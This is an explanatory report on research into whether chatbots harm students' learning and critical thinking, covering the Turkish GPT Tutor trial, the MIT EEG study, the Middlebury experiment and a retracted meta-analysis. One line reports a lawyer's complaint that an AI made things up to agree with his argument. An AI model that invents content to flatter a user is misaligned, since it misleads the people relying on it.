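Whether guidance will work depends a lot on why students misuse chatbots. A good lesson could help those who don't know that copying an answer teaches them little, but it won't do much for those who know this and copy anyway because a deadline is close. The OECD's January 2026 report on AI, as RTÉ described it, found that older students' main motives "often centre on convenience and efficiency rather than deeper learning," which suggests that better information won't be enough.

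Walker and Vorvoreanu cite a study in which graduate students who were thoroughly trained in writing with AI finished professional memos 64.5 percent faster and raised their grades from B+ to A. The students used AI to write the memos, so the study shows that training improves assisted performance. The researchers didn't test whether the students also wrote better without AI.

Schools can also teach about chatbots without using them in every subject. In one poorer American district, students built their own simple AI models and looked for questions that ChatGPT got wrong. A school could do that for a week and keep chatbots out of history lessons for the rest of the year.

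*An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) calls the technology "corrosive to the agency" of students and teachers and, like Kohn, denies that its spread is inevitable. The letter has a point, since schools can restrict even a widely used technology. Nearly every teenager has a phone, yet at least 38 American states still restrict or ban phones in school. But chatbots are harder to restrict, because a teacher who can see a phone on a desk can't see what a student typed into a chatbot at home.

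### Why a teachers' union took the money

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, made a similar argument about its own position. It used the $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a National Academy for AI Instruction, which aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. OpenAI pledged $10 million, including $8 million in direct funding. According to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025), the companies get a chance to make inroads into schools and win over students.

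The AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) says the union acted "out of strategic necessity, not blind trust." The union argues that AI was already changing schools and that teachers who stayed away would have no influence over the changes. It concedes that many technology companies have not earned the public's trust. Teachers seem to want the training. Knox told Congress that 1,000 attended one online session.

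In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and Lauren Monaco, both New York chapter leaders, complained that the union had launched the academy with little input from ordinary members. They wanted it to teach about racial bias, the low-paid workers who help train AI, and data centers' use of water and power, and they did not want it to become a "rubber stamp for tech companies." They did not ask the union to give the money back. Another complaint concerns secrecy. According to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a blog post compiled for members, neither the contracts nor a full account of the money was public.

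The companies' money has won little union support for classroom chatbots. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on all student-facing AI in elementary schools, including tutors. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise not to influence the training, but had been slower to accept the academy's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products. So working with the companies has given the union control over how teachers are trained, but so far less influence over what the companies sell to schools. Weingarten now wants the federal government to develop research and training independently of AI developers.

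### Where the two sides disagree

The debate is mostly about uses that fall between a ten-year-old pasting her homework into an unrestricted chatbot, which hardly anyone defends, and a teacher drafting a quiz with one, which few oppose. Critics think regular use weakens students' thinking, while supporters think the effect depends on how students use chatbots. They also disagree about how much students who practice with a chatbot can do without it, and whether guardrails fix the problem or students get around them. Even a tutoring chatbot that does well in a short trial might do little good, or some harm, over years of ordinary use at school and at home.

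Even if chatbots turned out to teach well, people would still disagree about who controls the data children produce when they use them, and about what schools should do while they wait for better evidence. A student who was 16 when Estonia's program began will probably have left school before anyone knows its long-term effects.

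## Do chatbots weaken critical thinking?

Most of the alarming headlines about chatbots and critical thinking come from two 2025 studies, a Microsoft survey of people at work and an MIT experiment that recorded university students' brain activity. Neither tested whether anyone had become worse at critical thinking. A set of three experiments from 2026 comes closer, because the researchers took the chatbot away and gave people problems to solve alone. People who had used it did worse and, in two of the experiments, clearly gave up more often. But each experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, and all the participants were adults.

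People can think less during a task without losing the ability to think. A salesman who lets ChatGPT write a routine email puts less thought into it, but he may still be just as good at writing the next one himself. Only a test without ChatGPT could show whether he has become worse.

### The Microsoft survey

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 adults who used AI at work at least once a week. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Almost three quarters were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. Each described three tasks they had done with AI, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples. For example, a nurse had made a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and a teacher had generated a picture about hand washing.

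The researchers defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, a common classification of learning goals in education. It covers six activities: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them, analyzing a problem, combining ideas and evaluating the result. For each task, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, then rated whether each activity took more or less effort than it would have without AI. They reported critical thinking in 59 percent of the tasks. They reported less effort for understanding in 79 percent of the tasks where it was relevant, and for evaluating in 55 percent, with the other activities in between.

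Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The result that attracted attention was that with each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, the odds that a worker reported any critical thinking fell by half. For a worker with a 50 percent chance of reporting it, one more point lowers the chance to about 33 percent. By contrast, each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30 percent, even though self-confident workers found that some of the thinking took more effort.

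Task difficulty could explain the halved odds even if AI didn't weaken anyone's thinking. People probably trust AI most with easy tasks, which don't need much critical thinking. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant." Lee and colleagues recorded each task's type but not its difficulty, so they couldn't separate the effect of trust from the effect of easiness. They write that their analysis "does not establish causation."

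Self-reports are another problem because some participants confused using less effort with thinking less critically. A manager who asks a chatbot for ten objections to her plan and then weighs each one may do less work but more evaluating than she would have alone. Workers also spent less time gathering information and more time checking it. One lawyer, for example, complained that the AI made things up to agree with whatever he was arguing.

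The survey is more useful for explaining why people don't check a chatbot's answers. In their written responses, 83 of the 319 participants described trusting or relying on the AI, 44 mentioned lack of time, and 58 had trouble checking the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. Only 13 said they thought critically to improve their own skills. A student with homework due tomorrow on a new topic is short of both time and knowledge, so the worry about schools is reasonable, even though the survey didn't test it.

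The word "atrophied" appears in the paper only in the introduction, where the researchers summarize a much older argument that automating all routine work leaves people without practice, and so "atrophied and unprepared" when something unusual happens. The headline of *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025), in Fortune, presented those words as the new study's warning about AI, though the article itself said only that leaning on AI was associated with weaker critical thinking. Landymore, writing about school chatbots in Futurism, later reported atrophy as the study's finding. Lee and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not measure whether anyone's skills declined.

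*AI bots may weaken critical thinking, study warns* (El.kz, 2026), an article about schools that relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, cites the survey without mentioning that the participants were working adults. It also says that users do less problem-solving and analysis as their trust in AI "increases." That sounds like a change in people over time, but the researchers only compared tasks and people at one moment. But the researchers themselves make a causal claim when they write that AI "can inhibit critical engagement with work."

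### Your Brain on ChatGPT

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine with AI answers switched off, or with no tools. Each group had 18 people. Participants came from five universities around Boston and were aged 18 to 39, with an average age of 23. In each of three sessions, they had 20 minutes to write on a question from old SAT exams, such as whether having too many choices is a problem.

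Participants wrote while wearing a 32-electrode headset that recorded electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to estimate how strongly the signal at one electrode influenced the signal at another, which they call connectivity. Overall, connectivity was strongest in people writing without tools, weaker in those using a search engine, and weakest in those using ChatGPT. This is roughly the pattern to expect if ChatGPT was doing part of the work. Recordings made while people use ChatGPT can't show how well they will think later without it.

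The memory result is easier to interpret. After the first essay, the researchers asked everyone to quote a sentence from what they had just written. None of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, compared with 15 of the 18 search engine users and 16 of the 18 people who had no tools. This large gap shrank once people knew the question was coming. Among the ChatGPT users, 14 quoted correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, compared with 16 in each of the other groups both times. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the later gaps.

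People who paste in a paragraph can't quote it because they didn't write it. That matters for school essays, but quoting isn't a test of critical thinking. Asking people to summarize their own arguments would be a better test. The researchers did ask this, but they didn't report the results.

The paper's subtitle refers to "cognitive debt," the idea that relying on AI now weakens people's own thinking later. Only the fourth session could test this, because it was the first in which ChatGPT users had to write without it. Just 18 people came back. Nine switched from ChatGPT to writing without tools, and the other nine did the reverse. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than the no-tools group had reached by its third session, which Kosmyna and colleagues treat as a sign of cognitive debt.

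Practice could explain the former ChatGPT users' lower connectivity just as well. They were writing their first essay alone with a headset on, while the no-tools group had written three by its third session. Their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its own first session, although returning to a topic they had already written about may have helped. Human teachers also gave their unaided essays high marks, so any cognitive debt didn't show in their writing.

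The paper reports the fourth session's memory result inconsistently. In the results section, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users could quote their unaided essays correctly, but only one of the nine people newly using ChatGPT could. The discussion section reverses these numbers. If the results section is right, people remember little of an essay they write with ChatGPT but remember their essays well as soon as they stop using it. It would be far more worrying for schools if the discussion is right, because that would mean using ChatGPT in earlier sessions damaged people's memory for an essay they later wrote themselves.

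Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out this contradiction and many other problems in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that the experiment needed about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a strict standard, but even the more usual 80 percent would take around 100 people. They also couldn't tell how the researchers chose up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, or whether the researchers consistently corrected for running so many. Without a correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance.

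Stanković and colleagues also argue that the search engine group undermines the idea of cognitive debt, because its members had outside help yet remembered their essays as well as people who had none. This objection is weaker, because a search engine, unlike a chatbot, finds material but leaves the student to write the essay.

Some of the researchers' warnings are milder than the press coverage. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists to avoid words such as "dumb," "brain rot," "harm" and "damage," and say they want feedback and expect other studies with different people and tasks. The FAQ is written for the press and doesn't cover the statistical criticisms. According to Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?*, the MIT Media Lab has since stopped giving interviews about the study because its policy is now not to promote research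 before peer review.

In TIME, Andrew Chow wrote that the paper suggests chatbots could harm learning, "especially for younger users." The youngest participant was 18. Chow did mention the small sample, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* opened with scientists' warnings against overinterpreting the experiment. But Kosmyna and colleagues also encourage a dramatic reading when they write in the paper's summary that ChatGPT users underperformed "over four months." The researchers needed four months to schedule everyone, and each person in the ChatGPT group spent at most an hour writing with it over the first three sessions.

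### What happened when the chatbot disappeared

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on what people could do right after using a chatbot. The participants were 1,222 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, which accepts only adults.

In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems, the hardest of which were similar to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). The AI group had a chatbot for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. The control group had no chatbot. Pay didn't depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

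On the last three problems, the control group solved 74 percent and the former chatbot users solved 57 percent, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. The former chatbot users also skipped 20 percent of these problems, compared with 11 percent for the control group. Because there was no penalty for wrong answers, the researchers treat skipping as giving up.

This first experiment had a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They tried to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with a chatbot could pass without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were already bad at fractions.

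Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment, which was also the largest. Everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers used it to decide whom to drop. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that disappeared when the chatbot did, in case losing something from the screen was itself distracting. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or 0.20 SD, with former chatbot users solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group solving 77 percent. That is about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The former chatbot users also skipped slightly more problems, 10 percent versus 7 percent, but chance could explain that difference.

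The third experiment used eight reading questions from SAT practice materials. The chatbot group had the chatbot for the first five questions but not for the last three. On those last three, they got 76 percent right and the control group got 89 percent, a gap of 0.42 SD. The chatbot group also skipped 8 percent of them, compared with 1 percent for the control group. With only 168 people left in the analysis, the true gap in scores could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.7 SD.

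Having the chatbot lowered unaided scores in all three experiments, though the effect was smallest in the best-designed one. The evidence that people give up more is less consistent, but this appeared with both fractions and reading.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The answers came with large differences on the last three problems:

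| Use of the chatbot | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the table doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers aren't. Those who ignored the chatbot did 12 points better than the control group, even though neither group used any AI, which suggests that who chose each option matters a lot. Most likely, people who ignore a chatbot that would give them the answers are better at fractions, or more determined, than the average participant. People who asked for hints may also have been different from the start.

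The pretest gives some reason to think that starting ability doesn't fully explain the difference. The groups scored similarly on it, yet people who asked for answers later scored 11 points below their own pretest score, while those who asked for hints scored 5 points above theirs. But the pretest had only three easy questions, too few to measure ability well, and it didn't measure how much people cared about learning. Even if we take the scores at face value, people who asked for hints did no better than people who never had a chatbot.

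Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually hard. They also think people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they are capable of. A simpler explanation for the fractions results is that the control group had just practiced 11 or 12 problems and most of the AI group hadn't. Practice explains the reading results less well, because five questions aren't enough to make someone a much better reader. Annoyance at losing the chatbot might account for some of the skipping in the reading task, especially since participants were paid even if they skipped questions.

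If lack of practice is the explanation, outsourcing homework is still a problem, because a student can miss practice without any change in her character or brain.

The researchers also worry that small effects could build up over years of daily use, but they didn't test this. Everyone attempted the unaided problems immediately after losing the chatbot, so we don't know whether the difference would disappear by the next day or grow with repeated use.

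### Very little evidence about children

None of these studies included anyone under 18. Hardly any research has tested whether chatbots weaken critical thinking in school-age children, and much of the published work describes how students use chatbots rather than how well they think afterward.

*Portuguese secondary school students' perceptions* (Callado, Saúde and Araújo, 2025) found that students mostly used ChatGPT for schoolwork and considered it highly reliable, often without evaluating its answers. Similarly, in the reading experiment in Microsoft's review, high school students almost never questioned the chatbot's answers. But teenagers who don't question ChatGPT may not question their textbooks or the first Google result either.

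There is more research on university students, and the results are mixed. Refractor describes an experiment by Mathias Stadler, of LMU Munich, in which 91 students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen and then wrote an explanation without notes. Those who used ChatGPT found the task very easy but gave worse answers than those who used Google. In another experiment, with 150 business students, those who did badly on a first case study improved when they got ChatGPT for a second, while the strongest students did worse.

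Refractor also cites a survey of more than 600 people in which the heaviest AI users scored lowest on a test of critical thinking. The researchers tested the skill instead of asking people to rate their own. But people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, so the survey can't show whether AI use caused the low scores.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports more favorable results from a larger experiment, conducted jointly with Bocconi University in Italy on more than 1,000 students there. Students with ChatGPT produced better and more coherent work on a realistic assignment. An exercise in causal reasoning, a form of critical thinking, led students to a wider range of ideas. ChatGPT neither narrowed nor widened that range, according to Renda's account for the university. These results concern only assisted performance, but they suggest that a school with a chatbot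 would still need to teach reasoning.

Findings about adults could understate the danger for children. The adults in the fraction experiments had learned fractions years earlier and were at worst a little rusty. A ten-year-old who hands the same problems to a chatbot may never learn fractions in the first place, so "atrophy" doesn't describe the risk to her.

The danger could also be smaller than the adult findings suggest. Liu and colleagues studied paid participants who had no particular reason to learn fractions, had no teacher present, and used a chatbot that gave answers on request. A supervised class using a tutoring chatbot differs in all these respects.

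To test directly whether chatbots weaken critical thinking, researchers could randomly assign some classes to use one for a school year, then ask every student to find the flaws in a bad argument without a chatbot's help. The best-known trial with teenagers, in Turkey, took the chatbot away before the exam, but the exam tested mathematics rather than the ability to evaluate arguments.

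## What students can do once the chatbot is taken away

Researchers know only slightly more about how chatbots affect learning in ordinary school subjects than about how they affect critical thinking. The Stanford review that Riley cites, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect among more than 800. None of the 20 tested an AI tool for students in an American school. When Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review in November 2026, the collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and 52 of them had evidence that strong. Five of the new papers in that group tested tools for students in American schools.

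To be included, a paper had to compare people who got an AI tool with similar people who didn't. Most were randomized trials, but the reviewers also accepted studies with a carefully chosen comparison group. For the update, they used Google's Gemini for the first screening. It scored each study on eight points, such as whether the groups were alike at the start and whether the outcome measure was reliable, and the lowest score on any point ruled the study out. Stanford researchers then read the papers that passed, plus 16 late additions, and accepted 32 of the 97.

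The figure of 52 out of 1,686 makes the field look worse than it is, because most of the papers were not designed to measure an effect in this way. Many review other research or describe how students use AI. Of the 868 papers added for the update, only 201 were trials or comparisons of the right kind, and about one in six of those passed.

But a study could pass without being large or relevant to children. The 52 that passed include the MIT essay experiment, with 54 participants, and a trial with only 20 programming students. Most of the studies of student tools took place in higher education, and when the reviews give a grade level, it is never below fifth grade.

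Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who have it produce work for them, though neither use improves learning consistently. Students often enjoy an AI tool without learning more. Some American studies found gains that lasted from three days to a week, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether gains last longer.

### A mathematics trial in Turkey

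The best-known evidence of harm to schoolchildren comes from a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the trial in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, and reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The students had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, then the students worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted toward the students' grades.

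The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and the rest also had GPT Tutor, which gave hints. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers instructed both to tutor the student. But they also told GPT Base to follow the student's instructions carefully, so students could get the answer by asking for it. They told GPT Tutor never to reveal the full solution, and gave it the correct answer to each problem, a list of common mistakes and teachers' advice on how to respond to those mistakes.

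One problem was to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked GPT Base for the answer, it would typically give her a complete solution. GPT Tutor would ask what she had done so far. If she hadn't started, it would ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it would tell her that the equation wasn't yet in the right form to read off the slope.

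Here are the average scores out of 100. The scores for the two chatbot groups combine the textbook group's average with each chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practicing with GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot, raised students' practice scores by 48 percent but lowered their exam scores by 17 percent, compared with practicing without one. The 17 percent is relative to a low average score, so the loss was 5.4 points out of 100. That is about 0.2 SD, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. A simpler comparison that the researchers had planned in advance showed a loss of 3.5 points.

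Each exam came right after the practice, so the trial shows that students learned less from that day's session, but not whether they were worse at mathematics months later. The school also wasn't typical. More than three quarters of the students had two parents with college degrees, and 62 percent had a private tutor, so some could presumably learn at home what they missed in class.

The students didn't notice the loss, so a school that asked them whether the chatbots were working would have been misled. GPT Base users rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as the textbook group did. GPT Tutor users thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise, although their scores were no higher. Both groups were willing to give up two to four more minutes of exam time than the textbook group in exchange for AI help.

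### Half the chatbot's answers were wrong

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its reasoning was wrong in 42 percent of its answers, and most of the other wrong answers contained arithmetic errors.

These errors don't seem to explain the poor exam results. If students had studied the wrong solutions and believed them, they should have done especially badly on the exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong. The chatbot's faulty reasoning clearly lowered practice scores but made no clear difference to scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mainly using the chatbot as a "crutch" and copying its answers without thinking about them. The chat records fit this explanation, since 49 to 68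 percent of students' first messages to GPT Base, depending on the session, just repeated the question or asked for the answer.

GPT Base's errors may still have caused some of the loss in exam scores. For problems it always got right, the estimated loss in the same analysis is 3.5 points, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero.

This matters because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and today's chatbots would get almost all high school mathematics problems right. A student who copied from one would do even better on practice problems. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised scores on the problems it always got right by 36 points, about as much as GPT Tutor did. The student's exam score is harder to predict, because she would have a correct solution to learn from if she read it, but even less reason to try the problem herself.

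### What the guardrails achieved

Students with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower on the exam than students with textbooks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the guardrails largely removed the loss but produced no clear gain, which is disappointing for a tool that more than doubled practice scores. The trial was precise enough to make a gain of more than 0.1 SD unlikely.

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025 under a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students in the trial learned about as much from a chatbot with guardrails as from a textbook, although someone who read only the new title might think they learned more from the chatbot.

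The trial also can't show which guardrail made the difference. GPT Tutor withheld answers from students, but it also had the correct answers and the teachers' advice, and GPT Base had neither. Preparing that material for every problem takes a lot of work, and a school that switches on a ready-made tutoring chatbot hasn't done it. Later trials of other tutoring chatbots have had mixed results.

The guardrails changed how students practiced. By the fourth session, students most often started conversations with GPT Tutor by proposing an answer, which hardly any did with GPT Base. They also spent 13 percent more time with GPT Tutor. Somewhat surprisingly, this extra effort didn't lead to better exam scores. Perhaps students relied on the hints the way others relied on the answers, and got stuck when nobody was there to suggest the next step.

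Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not on the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

### College students who learned more with ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an unrestricted chatbot improved learning in a randomized trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while the rest had only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they came back for a second test and another essay, again without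 help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and hardly any had looked up the topic in between.

Students without AI averaged 56 percent on the first test, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). The first test had only five questions and the second had ten, so each gain was about four tenths of a question. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the later one would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

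Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. The later gain doesn't have this problem, because nobody reported breaking the rules in the second session and the supervisors didn't catch anyone.

Graders also rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, which isn't surprising, since ChatGPT had written some of the text. They rated the group's second essays 0.24 SD higher, although the students wrote those alone. Chance could again account for the later difference, but it is at least evidence that the students had learned more than a few isolated facts.

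Contractor and Reyes also used the ChatGPT logs to compare students who had AI do the work with students who used it only for support, mainly by asking for explanations. Students who had AI do the work wrote first essays that were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but their second essays were slightly worse. Their test scores fell from 0.29 SD above the no-AI group to 0.24 SD below it. Students who used AI only for support scored 0.34 SD above the no-AI group on the first test and were still 0.24 SD above it a week later.

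Both the critics and the supporters of guided use would expect this, but the comparison is weak because people chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, as in the fractions experiment. Only 9 percent of the AI users, about six people, had it do the work for them. Another 27 percent did some of both, and they had the largest gains on the first test.

The Middlebury students who had used AI judged its effect better than the Turkish students did. On average, they guessed that it had raised their scores on the second test by 3.0 percentage points, close to the actual 3.9. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points. Almost all of them were already familiar with AI, since more than 80 percent of students at the college used it, so they evidently hadn't found out from ordinary use of ChatGPT how much they learned from it.

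### Reading with a chatbot or with notes

A third useful trial involved 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England. According to Walker and colleagues, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had students study two passages by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Students who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered the passages better than those who used only the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes put the benefit of adding note-taking to chatbot use at 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Students still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. This is the reading experiment from Microsoft's review, in which students almost never questioned the chatbot's answers.

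The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which is even older and weaker than GPT-4. A newer model would explain difficult passages better, which might help, but a clearer explanation doesn't make students decide what is important and put it into words, as taking notes does.

This trial compared the chatbot with note-taking, a good way to study, rather than with reading the passage once, so it doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone's reading. It does suggest that a teacher who allows a chatbot for reading should have students take notes too.

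### Why the results differ

Age may partly explain why the results for unrestricted chatbots were bad for teenagers in Turkey, discouraging for teenagers in England and good for college students in Vermont. The Middlebury students were also strong academically, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, and had presumably learned how to study. Age can't be the whole explanation, though, because results for university students vary too. In one trial that Walker and colleagues describe, 334 German university students learned more economics with a chatbot than with only a textbook. In another, students who could use ChatGPT while learning to program in Python did no better overall than students who couldn't.

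The time students spend may matter more. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. Outside a laboratory, students often use a chatbot to finish sooner. In a Brazilian trial, 85 business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, taking as much time as they liked. Those with ChatGPT reported spending 3.2 hours on the presentation, and the others 5.8. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT users did worse. They may have learned just as much per hour but spent 45 percent less time.

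Homework is more like the Brazilian trial than the one at Middlebury. Contractor and Reyes make a similar point themselves and don't claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. But the Turkish sessions had a fixed length, so differences in study time probably don't explain why GPT Base did harm.

The studies also differ in what they compared the chatbot with. At Middlebury, the alternative was searching the web and reading alone about an unfamiliar topic, and a chatbot that answers questions has an advantage over that. In Turkey, a teacher had already explained the topic, so students mostly needed practice, and GPT Base could do the practice problems for them. This suggests that the same chatbot might help at the start of a topic and harm a day later, though no trial has tested that directly.

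Some researchers have randomly assigned how students use a chatbot instead of letting them choose, which gives better evidence that it matters whether students use it for explanations or for answers. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which everyone had the same AI tool but researchers steered some learners toward using it for support. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests. The four include the English reading trial and the Turkish trial, where students with GPT Tutor did 0.18 SD better on the exam than students with GPT Base. A study of Chinese secondary students, though not an experiment of this kind, similarly found the losses mostly among those who rushed through their homework.

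The two exceptions suggest that schools may not be able to solve the problem with a lesson on good AI use. In one, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice got students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't improve.

### The retracted study that reported large gains

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies into one estimate, in a Springer Nature journal. From 51 studies, they calculated that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations and had moderate benefits for higher-order thinking and for how students felt about their learning. For almost a year, people could cite the paper as evidence that ChatGPT improves learning.

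An effect of 0.867 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 80 percent of her classmates. A school program would be very successful with an effect of 0.2, less than a quarter of that size. Wang and Fan suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, according to GovTech.

Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and it ranked in the 99th percentile for online attention, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). People in the education technology business shared it widely and used it to promote AI products for classrooms.

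In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic found many mistakes in how Wang and Fan had copied data from the original studies, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. Plagiarism Today reports that Wang and Fan included a study that was itself retracted, as well as others that were too small or reported effects too large to be believable. They also failed to weight the studies properly. Even with all their studies included, their own chart implied an effect of about 0.5 SD, not 0.867.

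A second critique, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, concerns unpublished studies. Researchers are more likely to publish a trial in which ChatGPT helped than one in which it made no difference, so the average effect in published trials is too high. Statistical methods can estimate by how much, though they involve some guesswork. In this case, the adjustment greatly reduced the effects and left no evidence of a benefit.

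The studies were often poor, which better arithmetic couldn't have fixed. According to a summary by the National Education Policy Center (NEPC), Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the research behind this meta-analysis and another favorable one, and concluded that most of it didn't properly compare students who had ChatGPT with those who didn't. For example, if a class got new group projects along with ChatGPT, the projects may have caused any improvement.

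The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026 (*Retraction Note*, 2026). Wang and Fan didn't respond to its messages. Ben Williamson, who had also called for a pause on AI in schools, had published a critique much earlier, within a month of the paper's appearance, and Ingebrigtsen and Lukic had asked for a retraction soon afterward. Williamson thought two and a half years after ChatGPT's release was too early for any meta-analysis, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

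The retraction doesn't mean that the real effect is zero. To put their own results in context, Contractor and Reyes averaged 14 other randomized experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average gain was 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That is less than a quarter of what Wang and Fan reported, but it would be a good result for a school program, and it counts against the idea that AI always harms learning. However, the experiments cover subjects from medicine to foreign languages, and many tested specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots, so a school can't use the average to predict what will happen when it gives Gemini to its ninth graders.

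## Do tutoring chatbots avoid the harm?

In short trials, tutoring chatbots seem to avoid much of the harm. In Turkey, students who practiced with a chatbot that gave hints did about as well on the exam as students with textbooks, while those with an unrestricted chatbot did worse. Google and its partners have since reported gains from tutoring chatbots in Britain and Sierra Leone, but teachers or tutors were closely involved in both trials. Grades fell when an American university added an AI tutor to its courses and let students use it as they liked.

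### How guardrails work

The simplest guardrail is a set of hidden instructions that the software sends to the model along with each student message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) prints the full instructions used in its British trial. The instructions were to act as a mathematics tutor, ask one question at a time, keep messages short and never give the student the answer. They also included sample replies, such as "What happens if we multiply these two numbers first?"

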